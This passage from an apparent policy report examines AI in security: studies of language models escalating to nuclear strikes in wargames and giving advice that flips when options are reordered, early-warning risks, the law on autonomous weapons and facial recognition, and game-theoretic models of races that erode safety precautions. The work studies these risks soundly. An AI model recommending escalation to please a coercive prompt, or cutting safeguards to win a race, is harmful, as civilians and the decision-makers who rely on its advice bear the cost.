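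A short instruction can also make a model escalate less. Elbaum and Panter reran part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Adding fewer than 50 words that asked it to think about de-escalation cut the average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear strikes. Making the model's output less random cut the score by 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their results show that the tendency to escalate isn't fixed, but an equally short instruction from an impatient commander could presumably increase it.

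The scoring used by Rivera and colleagues also makes mild escalation easy to find. They gave −2 points for a peaceful move, 4 for military posturing and 60 for a nuclear strike. A country that opened peace talks and made one show of force on the same day would therefore score 2, which counts as escalation. The very high score for a nuclear strike is reasonable, and they also published results using two other scales.

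League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that AI players escalate in wargames because of the goals the games set. In their own wargame, AI players representing two nuclear powers set their own aims and wrote their own moves instead of picking from a list. The players kept finding ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the border dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. Other researchers blame the training texts, which contain far more about coercion and deterrence than about backing down. League and Dawson had only a few runs of each version and say they cannot tell which explanation is right. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only the goals and the way players choose moves. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*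 (2026), which uses a game about a dispute over Greenland, also fits the idea that framing matters a great deal. All eight of its models escalated more when the prompt primed them for coercion, and emphasizing norms strongly reduced escalation.

### Would a military use the models this way?

No armed force is known to let a language model decide whether to go to war. More likely, a staff officer would ask a model for several ways to deter an opponent, with the risks of each, and a general would then choose one or none. The military's model would also have its own instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues warn that such a system could behave differently from the models they tested and needs separate tests. A nuclear launch in one of these games is therefore poor evidence that an army using the same model would launch.

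But real military instructions may resemble the harsher games more than the milder ones. A headquarters has an enemy, a deadline and an objective, and it rarely tells its planners to set their own agenda. Whoever makes the final decision may also rely too much on the software, as some staff at Central Command reportedly did with Maven.

The strongest reason for caution is that the models' advice was unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, changing only the order of the options, the models gave the same answer all five times for just 43% of the prompts. For 24% of the prompts, reordering the options was enough to switch a model's answer between nuclear and non-nuclear. Two officers could therefore ask the same question in the same crisis and bring their general opposite recommendations, each with a persuasive explanation. This instability matters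 more here than whether the models are more aggressive than people, because a general can allow for a consistent bias towards escalation but not for advice that changes when the options are reordered.

The models' answers also varied with the country they were advising. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This may partly reflect real differences in strategy, since some countries threaten to use nuclear weapons early. Jensen and colleagues collected no answers from human experts, so nobody can tell how much of the gap is reasonable.

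### Nuclear warning and command

Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. (The joint US–Chinese statement is covered in "Could rivals agree on limits to AI and check that they are kept?") A promise about the final decision doesn't cover the software that leaders rely on to know whether an attack is under way. This gap matters because a leader who believes that missiles will land in 20 minutes has little freedom left in making that decision.

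On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty near Moscow, had to tell his superiors within minutes whether the warning was real. He reported a false alarm because he thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds. Petrov had no power to launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. But it was a bad time to tell them an attack was real, because relations with Washington were very tense and Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner only weeks earlier.

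Better software might have recognised the clouds, which is a real argument for using AI in early warning. AI could also compare satellite and radar data faster than a crew can. But it might combine the data into a single confident verdict, hiding the disagreement between satellite and radar that gave Petrov a reason to doubt. An AI system would also have to learn from test launches and simulations, since nobody has recordings of a large nuclear attack. Petrov had never seen one either, but he could reason about what an American attack would be meant to achieve.

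Even an accurate warning system can give mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack is one in 1,000 each year, and the system detects every attack but also gives a false alarm once every 20 years on average. Then 98% of its alarms are false. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, 83% are still false. There would be far fewer chances to start a war by mistake, but an officer who had never seen the system fail would find it harder to doubt an alarm that was still probably false.

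Some governments may want less human control to strengthen deterrence. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that a nuclear threat can be more credible when an automated system backs it, because people then have less chance to change their minds. Automation could also reduce the pressure to launch early, since a leader who is sure that retaliation will follow an attack can wait and check a warning. However, a false alarm becomes much more dangerous if the automated system acts on it.

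### The case that AI can calm a crisis

Governments often prepare for the worst because they can't tell what an opponent is doing. Suppose a country moves 50,000 soldiers towards a border and calls it an exercise. Software could check satellite images every day for the field hospitals and stocks of ammunition and fuel that an invasion would need. If these are missing, the neighbour can wait instead of mobilising and frightening the other side. AI could also save some of the hours that analysts now spend sorting data, which would give leaders longer to think and help to prevent escalation.

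The argument depends on the intelligence being right. The partly AI-written report that nearly led US forces to intercept a Chinese ship shows how a false claim can create a crisis. Even accurate information isn't always calming. The software that finds missing field hospitals may also find the mobile missile launchers that a country relies on to survive a first strike, which gives that country more reason to fire early in a crisis. People and models can also draw the wrong conclusion from good information. In one of Payne's games, Gemini's output included a warning that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might hide preparations for a real attack, but Gemini still predicted restraint just before the nuclear strike that ended the game.

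There is better evidence that losing a machine provokes less anger than losing a crew. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off retaliatory strikes shortly before they were due, and said it would have made a big difference if someone had been aboard. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested the idea in *Wargame of Drones* (2022), in which national security professionals responded to crises where an opponent had shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. They showed more restraint when it was a drone. Uncertainty about what caused an incident can also help prevent escalation, because two governments that want to avoid war can agree to blame the software.

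This restraint could prevent a war after any particular incident, but drones may also make incidents more common, because governments will send them where they wouldn't send a pilot. Suppose drones made each shootdown half as likely to escalate. If shootdowns also became three times as frequent, the overall risk would rise by half, but if they became only 50% more frequent, it would fall by a quarter. The wargames compare reactions to one loss at a time, so they can't show which case is more realistic. To find out, researchers would need to know how many patrols governments now send that they would once have considered too dangerous.

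## Which laws already bind security uses of AI, and where do they stop?

The law of armed conflict applies to drones as it does to crewed aircraft, and human rights law applies to police cameras whether a person or a program compares the faces. Existing law also covers autonomous weapons, as A News pointed out after treaty talks in November 2026 ended without binding rules made for them. So the argument that AI in security could do more harm than good "absent governance" has to rest on gaps in existing law. Europe's most detailed AI law exempts armies and intelligence agencies, and the laws that do bind them mostly leave them to check their own compliance.

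### What attackers must do

Three rules of international humanitarian law matter most here. Distinction forbids attacking civilians or using weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military target. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm.

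These duties fall on people, whatever software they use. The officers who planned the strike on the school in Minab had to do everything feasible to verify that it was a military site, and commercial satellite images had shown for years that it was not. A new law on AI might have added little in that case, because the existing rule seems to have required the check that nobody made.

The rules are harder to apply to autonomous weapons because the person who switches one on doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) concludes that commanders must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period in which it is active. Suppose a commander sends a drone to hunt radar trucks for six hours. At launch the trucks are in open fields, but four hours later one parks beside a clinic.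 The drone can still identify the truck as a target, but the commander's judgement about civilian harm is out of date. Shorter missions over smaller areas reduce this problem. The ICRC also argues that an attacker can't use the weapon's speed as an excuse for skipping a precaution, such as a warning, that another weapon would have allowed, so the law may sometimes require the slower weapon.

The United States reads the same rules more permissively. In a 2024 submission to the UN, it said that soldiers may rely on a machine to select targets if they do so in good faith and with due diligence. Whether they have been diligent enough depends on how well the machine is likely to perform, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is. Both readings leave the legal judgement to a person, but they differ over how much that person must know about each strike.

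### A learning weapon under review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Suppose an army wants to buy a drone that patrols an area, recognises tanks with a camera and attacks them. The reviewer first asks whether Article 36 applies, and it clearly does. The reviewer then checks whether a specific treaty bans the drone, as treaties ban chemical weapons and blinding lasers. None does, so the reviewer has to work out whether the drone can comply with the general rules, above all distinction.

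In tests, the drone flies past 300 civilian vehicles and attacks none of them. With so few trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a fleet that passed 10,000 civilian vehicles would attack about 100 of them.

The reviewer can approve the drone with limits on its use. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, imagines an armed robotic vehicle that tells soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. A reviewer can approve such a weapon on condition that commanders use it only where it works, so our reviewer approves the drone for daylight and open country.

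But nobody can fully explain why the drone spared those 300 vehicles. Perhaps every tank in the tests was muddy and every civilian vehicle was clean, so the software learned to recognise mud. The ICRC holds that if users can't understand, predict or explain a weapon's output, using it is like firing blind, and the weapon is unlawful. How many weapons this rules out depends on what "explain" means. If engineers must trace the reasoning inside a neural network, few modern image-recognition systems would pass. If they only need to know how the weapon performs in given conditions and what makes it fail, thorough testing might be enough. The United States thinks that how people use the weapon is what matters legally, and that the type of algorithm is as irrelevant as the type of fuel in a rocket.

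The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a scenario that military lawyers and engineers discussed at a 2025 symposium. A drone stops recognising enemy tanks after the enemy puts tires on them, and engineers could retrain its software in hours. US Army rules would require a new legal review if soldiers modified the drone in a way that substantially changed its intended use or anticipated effects. Buchan applies a similar test, under which making a drone lighter to save fuel wouldn't require a new review, but letting a defensive cyber program strike back at enemy networks would.

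Retraining falls between these examples. The intended target is still a tank, but the drone might now attack a farm lorry loaded with tires, and the 300 trials tested the software before it was retrained. At the very least, someone should repeat the trials with civilian vehicles. Two army lawyers, writing for the Lieber Institute, worry that a single central office can't keep up, and suggest letting lawyers in the field do preliminary reviews or approve modifications. That would be quicker, but those lawyers would work alongside the troops who want the weapon, and Buchan doubts that legal advisers on the battlefield would always have the technical knowledge they need.

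A drone that keeps learning during its mission is harder still, because nobody has reviewed the version that attacks. The ICRC thinks such weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature. An army could avoid the problem by freezing the software before each flight and testing anything the software has learned before the next one. The drone would then adapt more slowly, which soldiers may resent when the enemy changes tactics every week.

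### How much a review is worth

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, though both conduct reviews as a matter of policy. Goussac and Liivoja argue in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026) that the Geneva Conventions, which bind every state, also support a duty to review, because they commit states to ensuring respect for humanitarian law. But states usually keep their reviews secret, so outsiders can't tell a rigorous one from a formality. Suppliers may also treat much of the information a reviewer needs as a trade secret.

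Decision-support systems may escape review. Buchan argues that Israel's Lavender is a "means of warfare" and needs a review because it helps identify targets, even though people make the final decision. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* takes a similar view, and adds that states should update the review whenever a modification changes the system's function or effects. But Buchan notes that the United States reviews only "weapons or weapons systems", which might not include Maven.

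Goussac and Liivoja conclude that reviews are essential but insufficient. A reviewer can apply existing law to a weapon, but can't decide for all states how much human involvement the law should require.

### What courts have told the police

Human rights law is the main limit on surveillance in peacetime. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and a state may intrude on it only if the intrusion has a basis in clear law, is necessary for a legitimate aim such as preventing crime, and is proportionate. To judge proportionality, courts compare the intrusion with what it achieves, whereas the proportionality test in war compares civilian deaths with military advantage.

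In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, complained that police had used live facial recognition near him in Cardiff, once while he was shopping and once at a protest against an arms fair. The Court of Appeal ruled that the force had broken the law because its policies left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to put the cameras. The force had also never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex.

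But Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges thought the effect on him was negligible, and said it didn't become weightier because the cameras had affected many other people too. That reasoning helps the police, because a force that scans half a million people can treat each intrusion as negligible without weighing their combined effect. *Bridges* therefore left police free to continue with clearer policies and proper checks for bias, and a judge found London's use of the technology lawful in April 2026.

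In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), necessity was a stricter limit. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him online and arrested him in the metro a week later, apparently using facial recognition to identify him and live cameras to help find him. A court fined him for not giving notice of a one-man demonstration that used such an object. The European Court of Human Rights found violations of his rights to private life and free expression. It doubted that Russian law was clear enough, but it decided the case on necessity. Because Glukhin had been peaceful and his offence was minor, it found that using such intrusive technology was not justified.

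The ruling came nearly four years after the arrest, when Russia had already left the Convention. Glukhin had no direct proof that the police had used facial recognition, but the court inferred it, partly because Russia gave no other explanation for how they had found him so quickly. Someone the police only scan and record may never learn there is anything to challenge.

The European Convention on Human Rights has no blanket exemption for national security. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights set out eight criteria for assessing laws that let intelligence agencies intercept communications in bulk. Buchan lists questions that remain difficult, including whether the right to privacy protects people outside the state's territory and how far it applies during a war.

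### The European exemptions

The EU's AI Act is much more specific about AI than the Convention, but its exemptions are wide. Article 2(3) excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies whatever kind of body uses the system, so it can also cover a private contractor working for an intelligence agency.

Article 5(1)(h) of the EU AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions. Police may use it to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious crimes on a fixed list, if the maximum sentence is at least four years. Ordinary theft is not on the list. In London, where the Act doesn't apply, theft and similar offences led to the most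 arrests.

Even when an exception applies, Article 5(3) requires prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency, police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. Under Article 5(5), each country must also pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions, so the ban is complete in any country that has not done so. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025.

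Searches of recorded video are legal under looser rules. Article 26(10) requires police to request approval beforehand or within 48 hours when they use such a search to look for a particular suspect. It does not require approval when they first identify a possible suspect from evidence directly linked to the crime. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this rule and most others on high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

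One piece of face-matching software can therefore fall under several regimes in the same city square.

| Who uses it, and for what | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Police scan the crowd live for a pickpocket | Banned |
| Police scan the crowd live for a murder suspect | Legal with approval, if national law allows it |
| Police search recorded video for the pickpocket | Legal, under the looser rules |
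| Soldiers scan the crowd live on behalf of the police | Same rules as for the police |
| An intelligence agency scans the crowd live purely for national security | Exempt |

A government could move a system from the first row to the last without changing its software. Suppose the police want to scan a demonstration for people who might cause trouble. The Act forbids that, so the interior ministry describes the operation as protecting national security and hands the cameras to the intelligence service. A court might reject that description. The EU's highest court held in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about phone and internet data, that a government can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security. The word "exclusively" also limits the exemption, since the Act still covers software shared with the intelligence service when the police use it. But somebody has to find out about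 the operation before they can challenge it in court. Article 8 of the Convention would still apply to the intelligence service's operation, but the AI Act's requirement of prior approval from a judge would not.

Tools can also move into military use. Buchan says that a state must start an Article 36 review as soon as it decides that surveillance software built for its police would be useful in war. The boundary between policing and war is less clear in countries where soldiers do police work. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues point out in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* that the same type of operation can fall inside or outside armed conflict depending on how intense the violence is. The law governing an army's drones might therefore change within a month from human rights law to humanitarian law, which is much more permissive about killing.

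The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024, has similar exemptions. Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the treaty. Article 3(2) lets states exempt activities that protect their national security interests from the treaty's new duties, such as assessing risks, though those activities must still comply with international human rights law.

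### Who answers for an error that nobody intended?

Suppose the tank-hunting drone destroys a school bus. The commander followed the review's conditions, the engineers tested the drone honestly, and nobody wanted to hurt a child. If the strike broke humanitarian law, the state is responsible for what its forces did. But the victims may have nowhere to bring a claim, because one country's courts generally won't hear a case against another country's armed forces.

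Criminal law offers even less. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians is a war crime only if the attacker meant to do it, and causing excessive civilian harm is a crime only if the attacker knew the harm would clearly be excessive. Commanders can be guilty if they should have known their troops were committing crimes, but a drone's mistake is not a crime by a soldier. Suing the manufacturer may not work either. In *Boyle v United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from many claims over design defects if they had followed reasonably precise, government-approved specifications and warned the government of dangers they knew about.

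The United States denies that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap. It says that soldiers and states remain responsible for what they do with any weapon, and that automatic logs could make strikes easier to investigate. The logs are an advantage if investigators can see them. Honest mistakes by people also often go unpunished. After the 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, a US Air Force review found no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

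AI makes this old problem worse by spreading responsibility for one error across more people. At Minab, the analyst who noticed that the site had changed, the staff who relied on Maven and the company that built the system can each blame someone else, and perhaps nobody did anything bad enough to count as a crime.

Negligence rules could close some of the gap. US military law already punishes negligent dereliction of duty. If an army made a named officer responsible for checking the age of the intelligence behind each target, that officer could face punishment for failing to check, without proof of intent to harm civilians. States could also pay compensation without waiting for proof of fault. Domestic policing shows that accountability doesn't have to depend on intent, since Robert Williams got his settlement from Detroit's police without having to show that anyone had meant to arrest the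 wrong man.

### Does existing law suffice?

ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the United States and Russia were among the states opposing a new binding treaty on autonomous weapons because they think existing law is enough. The best American argument is that a ban written today might block precise weapons that don't exist yet and leave armies with "dumb" ones that kill more civilians. The United States also rejects the popular demand for "meaningful human control", because an operator who reflexively approves every strike controls the weapon but exercises hardly any judgement. This is a fair criticism of a rule that merely requires a human in the loop, and the reports of 20-second reviews in Gaza support it. The standard in US policy is instead "appropriate levels of human judgment". "Has rivalry eroded safeguards in practice?" covers what has become of that policy.

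Russia goes further and holds that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. In the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Gerald Mako contrasts this position with Russia's conduct in Ukraine, where short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025. Some of the drones were guided by fibre-optic cable, so the operator had live video and could call off the attack until the last moment. Mako takes this conduct as evidence that existing law and national discretion aren't enough. It does show that Russia can't be trusted to judge its own compliance. But the pilots were apparently breaking existing law deliberately, and a treaty on autonomy wouldn't have covered drones they were steering by hand.

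The ICRC argues for new rules because the general ones are hard to apply and enforce. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Under its proposal, other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry civilians in the afternoon, whereas a tank remains a military object. A soldier's status can also change, and a machine may not notice that the soldier is wounded or trying to surrender.

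Such rules would also be easier to enforce. An outsider can rarely prove that a commander expected "excessive" harm, but can examine a captured weapon to find out whether its software is designed to detect people. States have added specific bans to the general rules of war before. Those rules already covered landmines, but most states eventually decided to ban all mines designed to be set off by people. In 1995, states banned blinding lasers before armies had used them widely.

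By March 2026 more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. But in August the ICRC complained that the draft text before the treaty negotiators did not ban targeting people and no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC considered the draft a good basis for negotiations but wanted both provisions included so that the text would do more than restate existing law.

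A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would forbid even an autonomous gun that defends a trench at night against advancing infantry, with no civilians for miles around. An army short of soldiers would lose a useful defense. Supporters of the ban have to argue that such guns would also end up being used near civilians.

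## Why would military rivalry erode safeguards?

Many safeguards put an army at a greater disadvantage if its enemy does not adopt them too. For example, an army that gives up autonomous trench guns may lose its trench if its enemy keeps them, but loses little if both sides give them up. A government that would happily accept a rule for everyone may therefore refuse to follow it alone.

Military rivalry would erode safeguards because of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself threaten others. A householder can put bars on the windows without endangering the neighbors, but states rarely have such a harmless option. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of Britain, which needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. The same navy could raid any coast and cut off any country's colonies, so other countries had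 to fear it whatever the British intended.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that tests of what AI can do are imprecise, so two governments may disagree about which of them is ahead. Safeguards are even harder to see from outside. If one country's officers spend half an hour checking each target, planners in a rival country can't easily know this. They may assume that the officers do little checking, and shorten their own checks. When the first country's spies find out, its officers have a new reason to hurry.

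### Two states and one safeguard

Suppose two rival states each decide whether to keep a safeguard, such as six months of testing before new targeting software enters service. If only one drops it, that state gains 2 by getting ahead and the other loses 6 by falling behind. Each state that drops the safeguard also makes an accident more likely, such as an unintended border clash, which adds an expected loss for both states. The table shows one state's total when that expected loss is 1 and when it is 4.

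| What the two states do | Accident cost of 1 | Accident cost of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the safeguard | 0 | 0 |
| This state drops it, the rival keeps it | +1 | −2 |
| This state keeps it, the rival drops it | −7 | −10 |
| Both drop it | −2 | −8 |

When the loss from accidents is 1, a state does better by dropping its safeguard whatever its rival does. It gets +1 instead of 0 if the rival keeps its own, and −2 instead of −7 if the rival drops it. Both states therefore drop their safeguards and end up with −2, although both could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises alone won't solve it, because each state gains by breaking its own.

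If the harm from accidents is set at 4, a state no longer gains by dropping the safeguard alone. It does best by doing whatever its rival does. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they wait for the stag, but most of whom go hungry if one runs off after a rabbit. Trust is enough to preserve the safeguard here, because with these numbers a state should keep it if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If the harm from accidents rises above 6, each state keeps the safeguard whatever the other does.

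Which game the states are playing therefore depends on how the harm from accidents compares with the gain from getting ahead (2) and the loss from falling behind (6). Only harm that the states care about counts. If a safeguard mainly protects foreign civilians, the state that drops it may bear almost none of the harm, so the game is more likely to be a prisoner's dilemma.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, uses different games to represent similar subjects. It presents talks on lethal autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a defence minister would most like to speed up while the rival holds back. But it treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

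*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma from a formula in which a state's security is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A state that slows down for safety loses capability, so it becomes less secure if its rival carries on. The formula leaves out accidents, which more or less guarantees the result. The paper's justification is that defeat is an immediate danger, while losing control of AI is a future one. Leaders may well think this way, but some accidents are immediate dangers too, such as a weapon shooting down a neighbour's airliner.

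Governments can also enter a race because they overlook the option of mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning the possibility that neither would.

Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly. A state that a surprise attack could destroy has to react to the first ambiguous sign, while one that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does.

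Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They assume that a state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. If leaders think a catastrophe would do little harm compared with losing the race, both states race, especially when they are nearly level. If leaders think it would do much more harm, the problem becomes one of trust, and if they think the harm would be great enough, each state pauses even if the other doesn't. In another case, the state that is ahead pauses out of caution, while the state that is behind races because it sees its only chance to win.

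Roussel and colleagues think the room for a mutual pause is small but growing, because experts and the public have become more worried about AI. Their worry is only indirect evidence of what governments believe. Such worry would probably do less to make states hold back on ordinary military AI, since a faulty targeting program would not threaten the survival of the state that uses it.

### How a narrow lead makes the leader careless

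Safety is usually a matter of degree, and the best-known model of an AI race treats it that way. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, but says the model also suits other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own system works, 1 − *e* if a rival's works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

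Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can respond to the leader's choice of *s* in two ways.

- It can let the leader win. The leader's system works with probability *s*, so this is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower.
- It can overtake. To get the higher score it has to set its own safety just below *s* − Δ. It then wins, and its system works with about that probability, so this is worth about *s* − Δ.

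The follower undercuts the leader when *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. If Δ/*e* is 1 or more, the leader can choose total safety and stay in front. Otherwise, it must cut its own safety to Δ/*e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. The follower gains nothing by undercutting the leader's safety. To win, it would have to cut its own safety to 0.05, for an expected payoff of 0.05. Letting the leader win gives it the same payoff, 0.25 × (1 − 0.8). Halving the enmity to 0.4 or doubling the lead to 0.4 would double the leader's safety to 0.5.

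The race leaves both teams worse off. If the leader could choose total safety without being overtaken, it would get 1 instead of 0.25, and the follower would get 0.2 instead of 0.05. The leader causes the danger by cutting corners, which it does even though it is ahead because it has to guard against what the follower might do.

Armstrong and colleagues also studied how the danger changes with the number of teams and with what the teams know. They drew each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum. A higher maximum makes skill matter more and cutting corners matter less. The table applies their formulas with a maximum of 2 and an enmity of 1.

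| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More competing teams usually increase the danger, and so does more information about the teams' capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to skip safety precautions. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the biggest risks, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. Extra teams make that less likely, so they can sometimes reduce the danger. In a model with a maximum capability of 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two such teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%.

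Openness can also be safer than secrecy when enmity is low and capability matters little. With maximum capability and enmity both at 0.5, two teams that know each other's capability have a 67% chance of disaster, compared with 78% if each knows only its own. These percentages show which changes make a race safer, but they are not forecasts, since nobody knows how to measure enmity or capability on such a scale.

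### Luck, secrecy and trust

In that model the state with the higher score always wins, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds a number for how decisive a lead is. If one state's score is 0.2 higher, it wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 88% of the time when it is 10. As decisiveness rises without limit, the leader's safety approaches Δ/*e*, its value in the earlier model.

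Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that luck matters less, because cutting corners on safety is then more likely to change who wins. Openness about capabilities is riskier than secrecy only when the race is highly decisive. If luck mostly determines who wins a close race, a state that sees a rival just behind it has little reason to panic.

The model becomes more worrying when the loser can also cause a disaster. That case is closer to military AI, because both armies deploy their systems. Each side's caution then slows only itself, while its rival shares the safety benefit. When neither side knows its own capability, both contribute equally to overall safety, and enmity is 0.9, each chooses a level of safety 45% lower than it would if only the winner's safety mattered.

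Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with older races. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped the United States would give up the race, but Americans who believed they were behind hurried to build more. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four.

During the Second World War, fear of a German atomic bomb pushed the Manhattan Project forward even though the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, and the test went ahead. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. The cases fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it because they were chosen to illustrate it.

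A larger lead doesn't always make a race safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, avoids a risky technology until it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in the same line of work, a larger gap raises the risk when hostility is high. A desperate laggard may use a weapon that it would keep testing if it were more secure.

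Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, ask why two rivals who would both like to stop might still carry on. They model firms but note that the model may also apply to states. Each step forward raises a firm's profits but risks a disaster that would ruin both firms. Suppose another month of development carries a 2% chance of ruin and would raise a firm's future profits by 3% if its rival stood still. The firm continues, but once the gain falls below 2%, it would rather stop, as long as its rival stops too.

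If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither races past that point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and have no good reason to continue. If firms learn this slowly enough, both may race until disaster. They may also do so if each thinks its rival is quite likely to be the kind that never stops. Learning faster isn't always better, though, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

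This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, for whom information is dangerous, but the information is different. Knowing how strong a rival is can start a panic, whereas knowing that a rival has stopped gives a state a reason to stop as well. States that want to keep their safeguards would therefore like to reveal what they do without revealing how good their systems are. ("Could rivals agree on limits to AI and check that they are kept?" covers whether they can.)

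### When a rule would help

The models don't imply that every safeguard needs legal backing. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) considers developers who can skip precautions and work 1.5 times as fast, but then lose everything with probability *p*. When the final prize is large and close, the results depend mainly on *p*.

If everyone skips precautions, developers win prizes 1.5 times as fast but keep them only with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the risk of disaster. The group is worse off when 1.5 × (1 − *p*) is less than 1, or when *p* is above 33%. But safe behaviour doesn't necessarily spread at that point, because careless developers have an advantage over careful ones. A careless developer takes the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a careless one, while a careful developer gets half against a careful rival and nothing against a careless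 one. Across both cases, the careless developer gets three times as much, before counting its extra speed and the risk of disaster. Safe behaviour therefore spreads only when 3 × 1.5 × (1 − *p*) is less than 1, or when *p* is above 78%.

A rule helps when the risk is between 33% and 78%, where caution would benefit developers as a group but is not in each developer's own interest. Above 78%, developers already have enough reason to be careful. Below 33%, a rule would slow them down for too little benefit. Opponents of regulation can fairly cite that last result, and Han and colleagues warn that regulating blindly may backfire.

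But the model counts only the racers' welfare. If rushed targeting software had a 20% chance of causing a disaster that killed only people in a third country, the model would still treat a rule against that software as harmful.

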